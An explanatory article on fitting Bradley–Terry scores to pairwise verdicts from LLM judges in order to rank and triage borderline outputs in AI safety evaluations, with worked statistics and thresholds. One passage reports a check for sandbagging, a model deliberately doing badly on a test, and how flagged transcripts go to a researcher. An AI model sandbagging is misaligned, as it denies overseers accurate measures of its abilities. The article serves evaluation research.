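# The Bradley–Terry model and LLM judges in deciding borderline safety cases

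## Safety evaluations, LLM judges and borderline cases

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of many comparisons between pairs of items into one score per item. Sports statisticians can use it to rank teams that have not all played each other. In AI safety, the items can be answers from a language model, and a second language model can act as a judge that must pick the more harmful of two answers. The resulting scores may help safety testers deal with the many answers that fall close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

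### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and counts how many of its outputs are too harmful. (Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities instead, such as the ability to carry out a cyber attack, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *LLM judges on trial*. Those raise different questions.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the response did not help with the harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), the rate was 94.67%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar measure, the safe completion rate, based on a yes-or-no judgement of whether each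 response stays within OpenAI's safety policies.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, calls expert humans the gold standard for grading model answers but notes that they are slow and expensive. Older automatic methods, such as searching the answer for certain strings, are cheap but fail as soon as the phrasing changes. Evaluators therefore increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. In several of the RAND tests, the best LLM judge did at least as well as non-expert humans at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the human comparison was a small pilot on essays and biology questions and did not cover harmful outputs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, are more guarded, describing the reliability of LLM judges as mixed and warning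 of systematic biases that vary with the type of response and the scoring method.

Even a perfect judge would need to know where the line is. Suppose the prompt is "How do I pick a lock?" and the rule is that an answer fails if it would let a beginner open somebody else's front door. Here are four possible answers:

- Answer A suggests calling a locksmith.
- Answer B explains how the pins inside a lock work and why picking is possible at all.
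- Answer C describes the general technique, without much detail.
- Answer D goes through one common brand of lock step by step and lists the tools to buy.

A passes, B probably passes, and D fails. C depends on how much a beginner could do with it, and two careful graders could easily disagree. The rule sets a safety threshold, the level of harm at or above which an output counts as a failure. C is a borderline case because nobody can place its harm above or below the threshold with the required confidence.

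Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs. In one borderline scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Many of these responses actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged them because of the procedural detail. A more lenient threshold might have removed much of the gap without any change in the model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards with the latest ones, because its policies and graders change over time.

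### Absolute ratings and pairwise verdicts

Both companies' measures are based on absolute ratings. An absolute rating is a label or number given to one output without comparing it to others. The simplest kind is a binary label, safe or unsafe.

A binary label doesn't show how harmful a response is, so if C and D both fail, they look identical in the results. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a practical problem because platforms serve different users and want to draw the line in different places. Binary labels also hide the guidelines behind them, so a response that counts as safe in one dataset may count as unsafe in another. *BingoGuard* instead uses severity levels, where level 0 is safe and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful, with a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, from weapons to privacy invasion. The rubrics draw on seven dimensions, including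 whether a response warns against the harm or supports it, and whether it targets one person or a group. For privacy invasion, a response that only discusses the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and actionable ones are level 4. On a similar rubric for locks, answers A, B and C would score about 0, 1 and 2, and D would score 3 or 4.

Yin and colleagues found that a safety classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for a rubric when ranking responses by severity. The predicted probability of "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with severity, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident on the milder responses. A classifier can be quite sure that an output is slightly harmful, so a response scored "97% unsafe" is not necessarily worse than one scored "70% unsafe".

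Severity levels still need a cutoff for what counts as harmful, and cases near that cutoff are again borderline. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how models behave as mental health counsellors, has an LLM judge rate each dialogue's severity from 1 to 5 and treats 2 and above as harmful. Two domain experts separately labelled 100 dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with them 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, depending on whose labels served as the reference, and caught over 91% of the dialogues they labelled harmful. *MHSafeEval* interprets this as strong alignment with the experts, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, conventionally "fair". Because recall was so high and κ so low, the judge must have flagged a large share of the dialogues that the experts labelled not harmful.

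A pairwise verdict is a judge's decision about which of two outputs is more harmful. Pairwise verdicts are useful because ranking two outputs is often easier than placing one of them on a scale. Almost anyone can see that answer D is more harmful than answer C without deciding whether C is a 2 or a 3.

LLM judges can give many answers the same score, a problem that direct comparison seems to avoid. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, so most pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The experimenters then showed 7,000 pairs to the judge, GPT-5, and let it answer A, B or tie. It almost always picked a side, and its picks recovered information that the coarse scores had hidden. However, the experimenters asked which answer was better, not which was more harmful. The paper also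 cites evidence that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of LLM judges of academic papers, gives more reason for doubt. Earlier research had found that comparisons picked out more highly cited papers than absolute ratings did, partly because the ratings bunched up at 6 and 7. Against human scores, however, comparisons lost their advantage once each method worked at its own base rate. The absolute ratings had ordered the papers about as well but were in the wrong place on the scale. This weakens the case for using comparisons in safety grading. A safety threshold does need ratings to be correctly placed, but an evaluator could also achieve that by recalibrating absolute ratings against some human labels, which takes one call to the judge per output instead of many.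 Pairwise verdicts therefore have to beat recalibrated ratings, which is harder than beating raw ones.

Dev and colleagues also see limits to comparison, since sometimes there is no second response and sometimes the evaluator needs a finer scale than "better" or "worse". Their most accurate method was also the simplest, a single rubric that the judge applies to one output at a time. It cut the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline LLM judges on four benchmarks, including HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistencies between the direct scores and pairwise verdicts of the same judges. Human annotators were also far from perfectly consistent.

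### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into scores, which can then be used to rank items and inform decisions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked on the same model in the 1920s to score tournaments.

In words, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In symbols:

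$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is an item's score. When "beats" means "the judge calls it more harmful", θ is a harm score. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 1 gives 0.27. If answer D has a harm score of 2 and answer C has 0.5, the model predicts that the judge will call D more harmful about 82 times in 100.

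These scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of an event. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring item.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the verdicts alone don't show where harm becomes unacceptable. Even if four answers are all harmless, the model will still rank one of them at the top.

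Readers who follow chess will know a close relative, the Elo rating. Elo uses the same curve in different units:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

One Bradley–Terry unit is about 174 Elo points. In practice, the two methods differ in how they calculate ratings. The usual Elo procedure adjusts both ratings after every match, so the final ratings depend on match order, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results together. *MemeArena* (2025), which ranks AI models by how well they analyse harmful memes, adopted the Bradley–Terry method for this reason.

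MemeArena ranks whole models, as do most leaderboards that use this formula. A method that does this very well could still be poor at telling whether a single output, such as answer C, should pass. A model can be compared thousands of times on many kinds of prompts, so its odd results average out. A single output may get only a handful of comparisons, and the evaluator still has to decide about that particular output.

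### From verdicts to a decision

Put together, a procedure for borderline outputs would have five steps.

1. **Choose pairs.** Comparing everything with everything is rarely affordable, as 1,500 outputs make more than 1.1 million pairs. The Bradley–Terry model is useful here because it can score items that never met directly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that set it against simply counting wins. With all the comparisons available the two were almost identical. With only some of them, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly but consistently better.

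2. **Ask the judge.** The question has to be about harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical chatbots by which answers people preferred, then let clinicians' explicit ratings of harmlessness and accuracy override the preferences, and the order of the models changed materially. The order of presentation matters as well, since some judges favour whichever output comes first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice with the outputs swapped. If the verdict flips, the pair counts as a tie or goes to a person.

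3. **Fit the scores.** A standard algorithm finds the harm scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, provided the comparisons connect the outputs well enough.

4. **Locate the threshold.** Because the scores are only relative, the evaluator needs anchors: outputs with known human labels that go into the comparisons alongside the new ones. If the anchors that people failed mostly score above 1 and the anchors that people passed mostly score below it, the threshold is somewhere around 1.

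5. **Send the uncertain cases to people.** Outputs well below the threshold pass and outputs well above it fail. Human reviewers get the rest. This three-way sorting is triage.

### How much of this exists in practice

All five steps have some precedent, but mostly in separate places and often outside safety.

*UtilityBench* (2026) covers the first three steps for the consequences of errors, a subject close to harm. Human annotators and LLM judges each picked the records with the greatest and the least consequences, and a Bradley–Terry model turned each group's choices into a complete ranking of 1,500 records. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order, and agreement rose as the researchers pooled more judges. That is encouraging, but a correlation across the whole range depends heavily on records that are far apart, so it is weak evidence of agreement on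 the ones next to a threshold. Researchers have also put harmful content on an Elo scale and ranked court rulings by severity. For the last step, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* mentions a 2026 project that fits a Bradley–Terry model to LLM comparisons in order to route marginal reviews of academic papers.

The AI laboratories' published safety tests look different. Anthropic grades responses to harmful requests one at a time, and its policy experts then read transcripts to describe what the scores don't show. Pairwise choices and Elo ratings do appear in the same system card's chapter on model welfare, where Anthropic offered the model choices between tasks over a 50-round tournament and fitted ratings to 3,640 of them. Harmful tasks ranked lowest, but the ratings measure which tasks the model picks, not how harmful any output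 is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, again reports a harmless response rate. OpenAI's headline measure for GPT-6 Astra is likewise pass or fail.

The closest thing to a pairwise safety test from a large laboratory is slightly older and used human judges. For its 2025 system card on GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to try to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw answers from gpt-5-thinking and the earlier model o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated which was safer. They chose gpt-5-thinking 65.1% of the time. That is a gap of about 0.62 between the two models' Bradley–Terry scores, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer was safe enough.

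Triage already happens without comparisons. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher received those that showed any sign of sandbagging or scored at least 3 out of 10 on an absolute scale of how concerning they seemed.

No common standard pushes laboratories towards one method. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single multidimensional safety protocol that developers apply consistently, and notes that organisations differ in their judges, threat models and reporting. No laboratory appears to have published a safety evaluation that runs all five steps on its models' outputs. Some may run all five internally, since system cards leave out much about how grading works.

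## What a Bradley–Terry score means and when it can be estimated

Fitting the scores uses by far the oldest mathematics of the five steps and is also the easiest to run, since it takes only a few lines of code. The risk is reading more into the scores than the verdicts support, for example by comparing scores from two different judges or trusting a score based on three comparisons.

### Origins

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical magnitude. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), a guide to using the method on British exam scripts, gives the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes as examples. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen sets off a reaction in the observer. He called this reaction a "discriminal process", a deliberately vague name that left open whether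 it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. In his account, the reaction to the same specimen varies from one look to the next, and an observer comparing two specimens picks the one that provokes the stronger reaction at that moment.

Zermelo worked on a similar problem in chess, and his 1929 paper already included a way of fitting the model. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the formula independently. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations, including one based on the playground game of conkers. Having so many derivations is a good reason to try the model first, but they don't show that an LLM judge's verdicts follow it, so evaluators have to check that on their own data.

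### Strengths and noisy impressions

The formula looks simpler if each output has a strength p, which is e raised to the power of its harm score θ:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}, \qquad p_i = e^{\theta_i}$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a strength, which works like a number of raffle tickets. If output i has 7 tickets and output j has 3, a random draw picks i 70% of the time, so the odds of i beating j are the ratio of their strengths, 7 to 3. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, scales the strengths so that their geometric mean is 1. An output's strength is then its odds of beating an average output, so an output with strength 4 should win four out of five comparisons against an average one.

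Thurstone's theory leads to the same formula by another road. Suppose that the judge's impression of output i on one occasion is its true score plus some random noise:

$$u_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The judge calls i more harmful than j whenever u_i is larger than u_j. The noise rarely changes the verdict if the outputs are far apart, but if they are close, the verdict is nearly a coin toss. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between the two noise terms instead has a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails.

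Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale for each choice. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, the noise is roughly normal, whereas taking the maximum of many stimuli leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum seems reasonable for harm, since one dangerous sentence can matter more than the rest of an answer. However, the choice makes little difference because the two models usually give very similar fits.

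In the noise picture, a judge's general severity doesn't affect its pairwise verdicts. If an overcautious judge adds the same amount to its impression of every output, that amount cancels when one impression is subtracted from the other, as Bramley explains for exam markers. A judge that flags far too much on an absolute scale, like the one in *MHSafeEval*, could therefore still produce useful pairwise verdicts. But the severity cancels only if it is the same for both outputs, so a judge that is harsh about drugs and relaxed about fraud would distort any comparison between the two.

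The source of the noise is less obvious with an LLM judge. Some of it comes from sampling, since most language models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can add more by varying the wording or the order of the outputs, or by using several judges. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, which fitted the model to comparisons of exam questions, set the judges' temperature (the amount of randomness in their sampling) to 0 where possible. A judge at temperature 0 will usually repeat its verdict, so asking it the same question a hundred times adds almost no information.

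### The likelihood and the fitting algorithm

Let w_ij be the number of times that i beat j, and n_ij the total number of comparisons between them. For any proposed set of strengths, the probability of the observed verdicts is

$$L = \prod_{i<j} \left(\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\right)^{w_{ij}} \left(\frac{p_j}{p_i+p_j}\right)^{w_{ji}}$$

In this likelihood, each pair contributes one factor for every verdict in favour of i and one for every verdict in favour of j. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the verdicts are independent. Bramley doubts that they are for human markers, who are likely to remember scripts they have already seen. A fresh call to an LLM judge has no memory of earlier comparisons, but a judge that misreads an output once may well misread it in every later comparison.

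Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make L as large as possible. At that maximum, the slope of log L is zero for each output, which gives

$$W_i = \sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

where W_i is the total number of comparisons that i won. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model expects. The best-fitting strengths are therefore the ones at which every output's expected wins equal its actual wins. Rearranging gives Zermelo's update rule:

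$$p_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(p_i+p_j)}$$

The numerator is the output's wins. The denominator counts its comparisons, but gives less weight to those against strong opponents. An output that wins half its comparisons against very harmful outputs therefore gets a higher strength than one that wins half against mild ones.

The unknown strengths appear on both sides of the rule, so it can't be solved directly. The evaluator starts with a guess, such as 1 for every output, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why a round never lowers the likelihood and why the process reaches the single best answer if one exists.

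The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each output. More elaborate versions add the probability of a tie to the model.

### A worked example

Take three new outputs, unrelated to the lock-picking answers, with these verdicts:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 70 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| B against C | 100 | 70 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
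| A against C | 58 | 49 | 49 to 9 | 1.69 |

A has 119 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 39. Starting from strengths of 1, the first round gives A a strength of 119 / (100/2 + 58/2) = 1.51. B stays at 1.00, and C falls to 0.49. Taking logarithms, and shifting the scores so that C is always at 0, the fit develops like this:

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
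| 1 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Final | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0 |

The final strengths are in the ratio 49 to 21 to 9, and applying the update rule again leaves them unchanged. For A, the denominator is 100/(49+21) + 58/(49+9), or about 2.43, and dividing A's 119 wins by it gives 49 again.

The fit is exact, which almost never happens with real data. There are three observed log-odds but only two score gaps to adjust, so an exact fit requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the sum of the other two. Here they do, because 0.85 and 0.85 add up to 1.69, apart from rounding. If A had beaten C in only 35 of the 58 comparisons, the algorithm would still have produced three scores, but they would have been a compromise that matched none of the pairs exactly. An evaluator can't detect this from the scores alone and has to compare the predicted win rates with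 the observed ones.

Zermelo's rule is slow on larger problems. Newman groups the same terms differently to get a faster rule with identical results. On simulated data with 1,000 players, it took 12 rounds instead of 1,270. On real data without ties, including dominance contests among wolves and monkeys, it was 3 to 41 times faster. For safety evaluations, the speedup is at most a convenience, because the calls to the judge cost far more than the arithmetic.

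### Only differences count

Statisticians call scores identifiable if the data could in principle determine them uniquely. Raw Bradley–Terry scores are not identifiable, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged.

Software gets round this by imposing a convention. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, make the scores average zero, while the Chatbot Arena leaderboard fixed the score of one model. Bradley and Terry themselves made the strengths add up to 1. Any of these will do, but somebody who doesn't know which one the software used can easily misread the output. With an average of zero, for instance, B in the worked example has a score of 0. Now add a fourth output that is 4 units more harmful than C. The average goes up, and B's score drops to about −0.79 although nobody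 has judged B any differently. A rule such as "fail everything above 0" would thus depend on what else happened to be in the batch. (Reward models have a harder version of this problem, with a separate unknown constant for each prompt.)

### The unit is the judge's noise

Fixing the zero point still leaves the size of a unit undetermined. If a judge perceives the real gap in harm with some noise, the verdicts depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. Ameli and colleagues show algebraically that doubling both the scores and the spread of the noise changes no probability. The Bradley–Terry model sets the noise to a standard size, so its scores are gaps in harm divided by the judge's noise.

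Suppose a second judge compares A, B and C with half as much noise. It would prefer A to B about 84% of the time instead of 70%, and A to C about 97% of the time. The fitted scores would be 3.39, 1.69 and 0, which are twice as far apart even though the outputs are the same. The gap between two scores therefore depends on the judge's noise as well as on the outputs, and a safety threshold of "1.5 above the reference output" would become stricter or looser whenever the evaluator upgraded the judge. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his unit "frankly subjective".

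All this assumes that the noise is equally large for every output. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through a case where it isn't. He imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, whose noise grew by half from each to the next. Observers would prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet one gap was one and a half times as large as the other. A Bradley–Terry fit to those two pairs would make the gaps equal.

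According to Bramley, Thurstone recommended the equal-noise version of his law only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned that noise could be unequal for complicated material such as English compositions and oriental rugs. He still used the equal-noise version most of the time. Answers from language models resemble English compositions in many ways. Judges are also probably noisiest on ambiguous answers, where the harm depends on who is asking and why, and those are often the borderline cases. Some extensions of the model estimate a separate reliability for each judge, but that doesn't help if the noise depends on the answer being judged.

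### When a score is infinite

The verdicts do not always determine even the gaps between scores. They do so exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Hunter gives this condition, which is due to Lester Ford in 1957. It can fail in two ways.

- **The groups never met.** If an evaluator compares answers about weapons only with each other, and answers about privacy only with each other, nothing determines the gap between the two topics. Any gap fits equally well.
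- **All the wins went one way.** If every weapons answer beat every privacy answer it met, a larger gap always fits better than a smaller one. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows and never reaches a maximum.

The simplest example is an output that has won every comparison. Its score is infinite, and an output that has lost every comparison has a score of minus infinity. The verdicts show that the winner is above its opponents but, as Bramley points out, not how far above.

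This happens often with small samples. An output that is 1.69 units above its opponents should win about 84% of its comparisons, so if it has only five, it will win all of them 43% of the time. Analysts often remove items that win or lose every comparison. Hunter, for example, dropped four of the 87 drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season because they had come last in every race they entered. A safety evaluator can hardly do the same, because the outputs that win every comparison are probably among the most harmful in the batch.

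A perfectly consistent judge makes the problem worse. If a judge at temperature 0 gives verdicts that all agree with one order from most to least harmful, every win across any cut in that order goes the same way. The condition therefore fails at every cut, and no gap has a finite estimate. The verdicts establish the order of the outputs but not the distances between them, because Bradley–Terry estimates distances from disagreement among verdicts.

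### Regularisation

The usual repair is regularisation, which means adding a mild assumption that holds the scores back from extreme values. Newman starts by assuming that, before any comparisons, an item's chance of beating the average item could equally well be anything between 0 and 1. The resulting formula is the same as if each item had played two extra games against an imaginary average opponent, winning one and losing the other. The update rule changes only a little:

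$$p_i = \frac{W_i + 1}{\dfrac{2}{p_i+1} + \sum_j n_{ij}/(p_i+p_j)}$$

Now every item has at least one win and one loss, and the imaginary opponent links them all together, so a finite solution always exists. The effect is easiest to see for an output whose real opponents were all exactly average:

| Comparisons won | Score without regularisation | Score with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 1.39 |
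| 30 of 30 | infinite | 3.43 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The two extra games barely change the score of an output with a hundred comparisons, but they pull the score of an output with only a few strongly towards the middle. This is statistically sensible, because three wins are weak evidence of extreme harm.

Regularisation pulls the scores of rarely compared outputs towards the middle. In most evaluations, the great majority of outputs are harmless, so the threshold is probably well above the average, and this pull makes a harmful output more likely to pass. If the threshold in the table were 2, the output that won 3 of 3 would fall below it, with a score of 1.39, only because it had been compared so few times. An evaluator who uses regularised scores should also check the number of comparisons, and should not pass an output merely because its score is low.

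Regularisation also can't make up for missing comparisons. Suppose an evaluator has a batch of bomb-making instructions and a batch of biscuit recipes, and never compares an item from one with an item from the other. Newman's method will still produce scores for both. But each batch's scores will centre on zero, because the only link between the batches is the imaginary average opponent, and the least harmful bomb-making instructions may well score below the most harmful biscuit recipe.

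### When counting wins is enough

If every output is compared with every other output the same number of times, an evaluator who only needs to rank the outputs can count wins instead of estimating Bradley–Terry scores.

In a balanced round robin, ranking outputs by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by wins, because each output's expected wins in the fitted model equal its actual wins. If output i has a higher score than output k, then i is more likely than k to beat any third output, and i is also more likely to win when the two are compared. So i has more expected wins than k, and therefore more actual wins.

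This follows from a more general fact, which Hamilton and colleagues discuss. When the number of comparisons between each pair is fixed, the verdicts affect the fitted scores only through each item's total wins, not through which items it beat.

Counting wins and fitting the Bradley–Terry model can rank outputs differently when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose output E beats output F in 7 of 10 comparisons. E also wins 27 of 100 comparisons with a very harmful output, while F wins 73 of 100 with a mild one. Counting wins puts F far ahead, because F has won 69% of its comparisons in total and E has won 31%. The Bradley–Terry model puts E ahead by 0.85, in line with their direct comparisons, because it accounts for E having faced a harder opponent.

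Lopsided schedules like this are likely in triage. An evaluator with a limited budget would want to compare borderline outputs mostly with others of similar harm, because those verdicts are hard to predict. Each output would then win roughly half its comparisons, and the evaluator would learn very little from win rates. Bramley notes that the estimated gap between two items does not depend on which others they were compared with, even if pairs are not missing at random. This holds only if the model fits the data.

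*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this helps in practice, in the win-counting experiment mentioned in the previous section. Five small open models compared 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each method's score is the rank correlation between its ranking and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The full set has 240 comparisons per article, counting both orders of each pair, and the reduced set has a random 48 of them.

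| Judge | Win ratio, 48 | Bradley–Terry, 48 | Win ratio, 240 | Bradley–Terry, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.6 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 30.8 | 33.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 | 33.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The proof predicts the near-ties in the last two columns. With a fifth of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model's advantage is only 1.8 to 2.5 points. For four of the five judges, Liusie and colleagues gained more by changing the model's input. They replaced each verdict with the probability the judge assigned to it, so that a 95% preference counted for more than a 55% one. With 48 comparisons, this version scored 1.3 to 6.0 points higher than the ordinary one. It requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers.

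These judges are old and small, and the task was judging summary quality, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to judging harm. Choosing pairs at random also favored win counting somewhat, because it didn't systematically give some summaries harder opponents. A triage scheme that picks its pairs deliberately should benefit more from Bradley–Terry. But Bradley–Terry can't make up for a poor judge. Even with every comparison available, the best correlation for the ordinary version was 43.6 out of 100.

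### How precise is a score?

Every fitted score has some sampling error. Hunter describes the standard way to estimate it, which starts from how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. A sharp peak means that even slightly different scores would fit much worse, so the error is small. For two outputs whose only link is n direct comparisons, the standard error of the gap is approximately

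$$SE \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}}$$

where P is the chance that the first beats the second. P(1−P) is largest when the two are evenly matched, so lopsided comparisons are less informative.

In the worked example, the 58 direct comparisons between A and C would alone give the gap between their scores a standard error of 0.36. The model also uses each item's comparisons with B, which reduces the standard error to about 0.24. The gap of 1.69 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.23 to 2.16. The gap between A and B is 0.85, with an interval of 0.47 to 1.23. With a tenth as many comparisons and the same win rates, the interval for A and B would run from −0.35 to 2.05, so the evaluator could not be confident that A is more harmful than B.

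The standard error of a single score can be quite misleading, because it depends on the convention that fixes the zero. Hunter's NASCAR results, from an extension of the model to races with many drivers, show this nicely. He set the score of one driver, A. Cameron, to zero. Cameron's standard error is therefore also zero, although he drove in only one race and hardly anyone in the table is less well measured. Mark Martin drove in all 36 races and has a standard error of 1.05, much of which must really be uncertainty about Cameron. To compare Martin with another regular driver, one needs the standard error of the difference between them:

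$$SE(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i, \theta_j)}$$

The covariance term removes the uncertainty that the two scores share. Software that prints only a standard error for each score omits this covariance. For safety decisions, the relevant gap is usually between an output's score and the scores of the anchors near the threshold.

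The same results also show why the standard errors matter. Of the ten drivers with the best average finish, P. Jones has the highest score, but he entered only one race, in which he came fourth. His score is 4.15 with a standard error of 1.57, while Martin's score is 2.08. Anyone who ranked the drivers by score alone would put Jones well ahead of Martin on the basis of one race.

Hunter warns against taking these standard errors too literally, because there is always some chance that an item wins every comparison and gets an infinite score, which no finite error can describe. Repeatedly simulating the comparisons has the same problem, because some of the simulated sets will have no solution. Regularisation avoids this, as do methods that treat each score as a range of possible values from the start. One such method is TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games. *Generalised Probabilistic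 Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model.

None of these methods corrects for a judge that is wrong in the same way every time. If an LLM judge consistently mistakes a polite tone for harmlessness, more comparisons will shrink the standard error around the wrong score. Repeating one question a hundred times at temperature 0 makes the reported standard error about ten times too small, because the formula treats a single verdict as a hundred independent ones.

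## Placing a safety threshold on a relative scale

Bradley–Terry scores rank outputs by harm, but they do not determine how harmful an output must be to fail. Even with a perfect judge and unlimited comparisons, an evaluator needs another basis for setting that threshold.

### Same scores, very different harm

Suppose a judge compares answers within two batches, one with three answers about getting red wine out of a carpet and the other with three sets of instructions for making a nerve agent. The judge has to name the more harmful answer in each pair. It can do this even for the carpet answers, since one of them recommends ammonia without mentioning ventilation. If the win rates in both batches match the worked example in the previous section, both batches get scores of 1.69, 0.85 and 0. A rule that fails everything above 1 would then fail one carpet answer and pass two sets of nerve agent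 instructions.

As with the bomb-making instructions and the biscuit recipes, more comparisons inside each batch wouldn't help. A quota such as "fail the worst 10%" wouldn't help either, because it fails a tenth of any batch, however harmless or harmful. Comparing the two batches with each other would show that the nerve agent instructions are far above the carpet answers, but not where the threshold lies, or even whether it lies between them. To place the threshold, a person has to decide at some point whether a particular output is acceptable.

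### A published result with an unexplained cut

Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, used a method similar to the procedure for borderline outputs, and their results show how easily readers can overlook the choice of threshold. They took 1,000 workplace emails and inserted microaggressions (subtle slights against a group) into a random 500. GPT-4o-mini compared each email with a random selection of the others, answering only "A" or "B", and the Elo formula turned its answers into ratings. For comparison, the researchers also prompted a model to classify each email on its own, without giving it examples.

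| | Comparisons with Elo | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Precision (share of flagged emails that were harmful) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Recall (share of harmful emails that it flagged) | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Direct prompting was almost always right when it flagged an email, but its threshold for flagging was so high that it missed half of the harmful ones. Akben and Satko attribute this kind of failure largely to the moderation built into language models, which asking only for a choice between A and B is less likely to trigger.

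Calculating accuracy from Elo ratings requires a threshold above which an email counts as harmful. Akben and Satko don't state how they chose theirs, but their reported precision and recall are equal. This happens only when a method flags as many emails as are actually harmful, which here is about half. A threshold in the middle of the ranking would do that, but it would work well only because the researchers had made half of the emails harmful.

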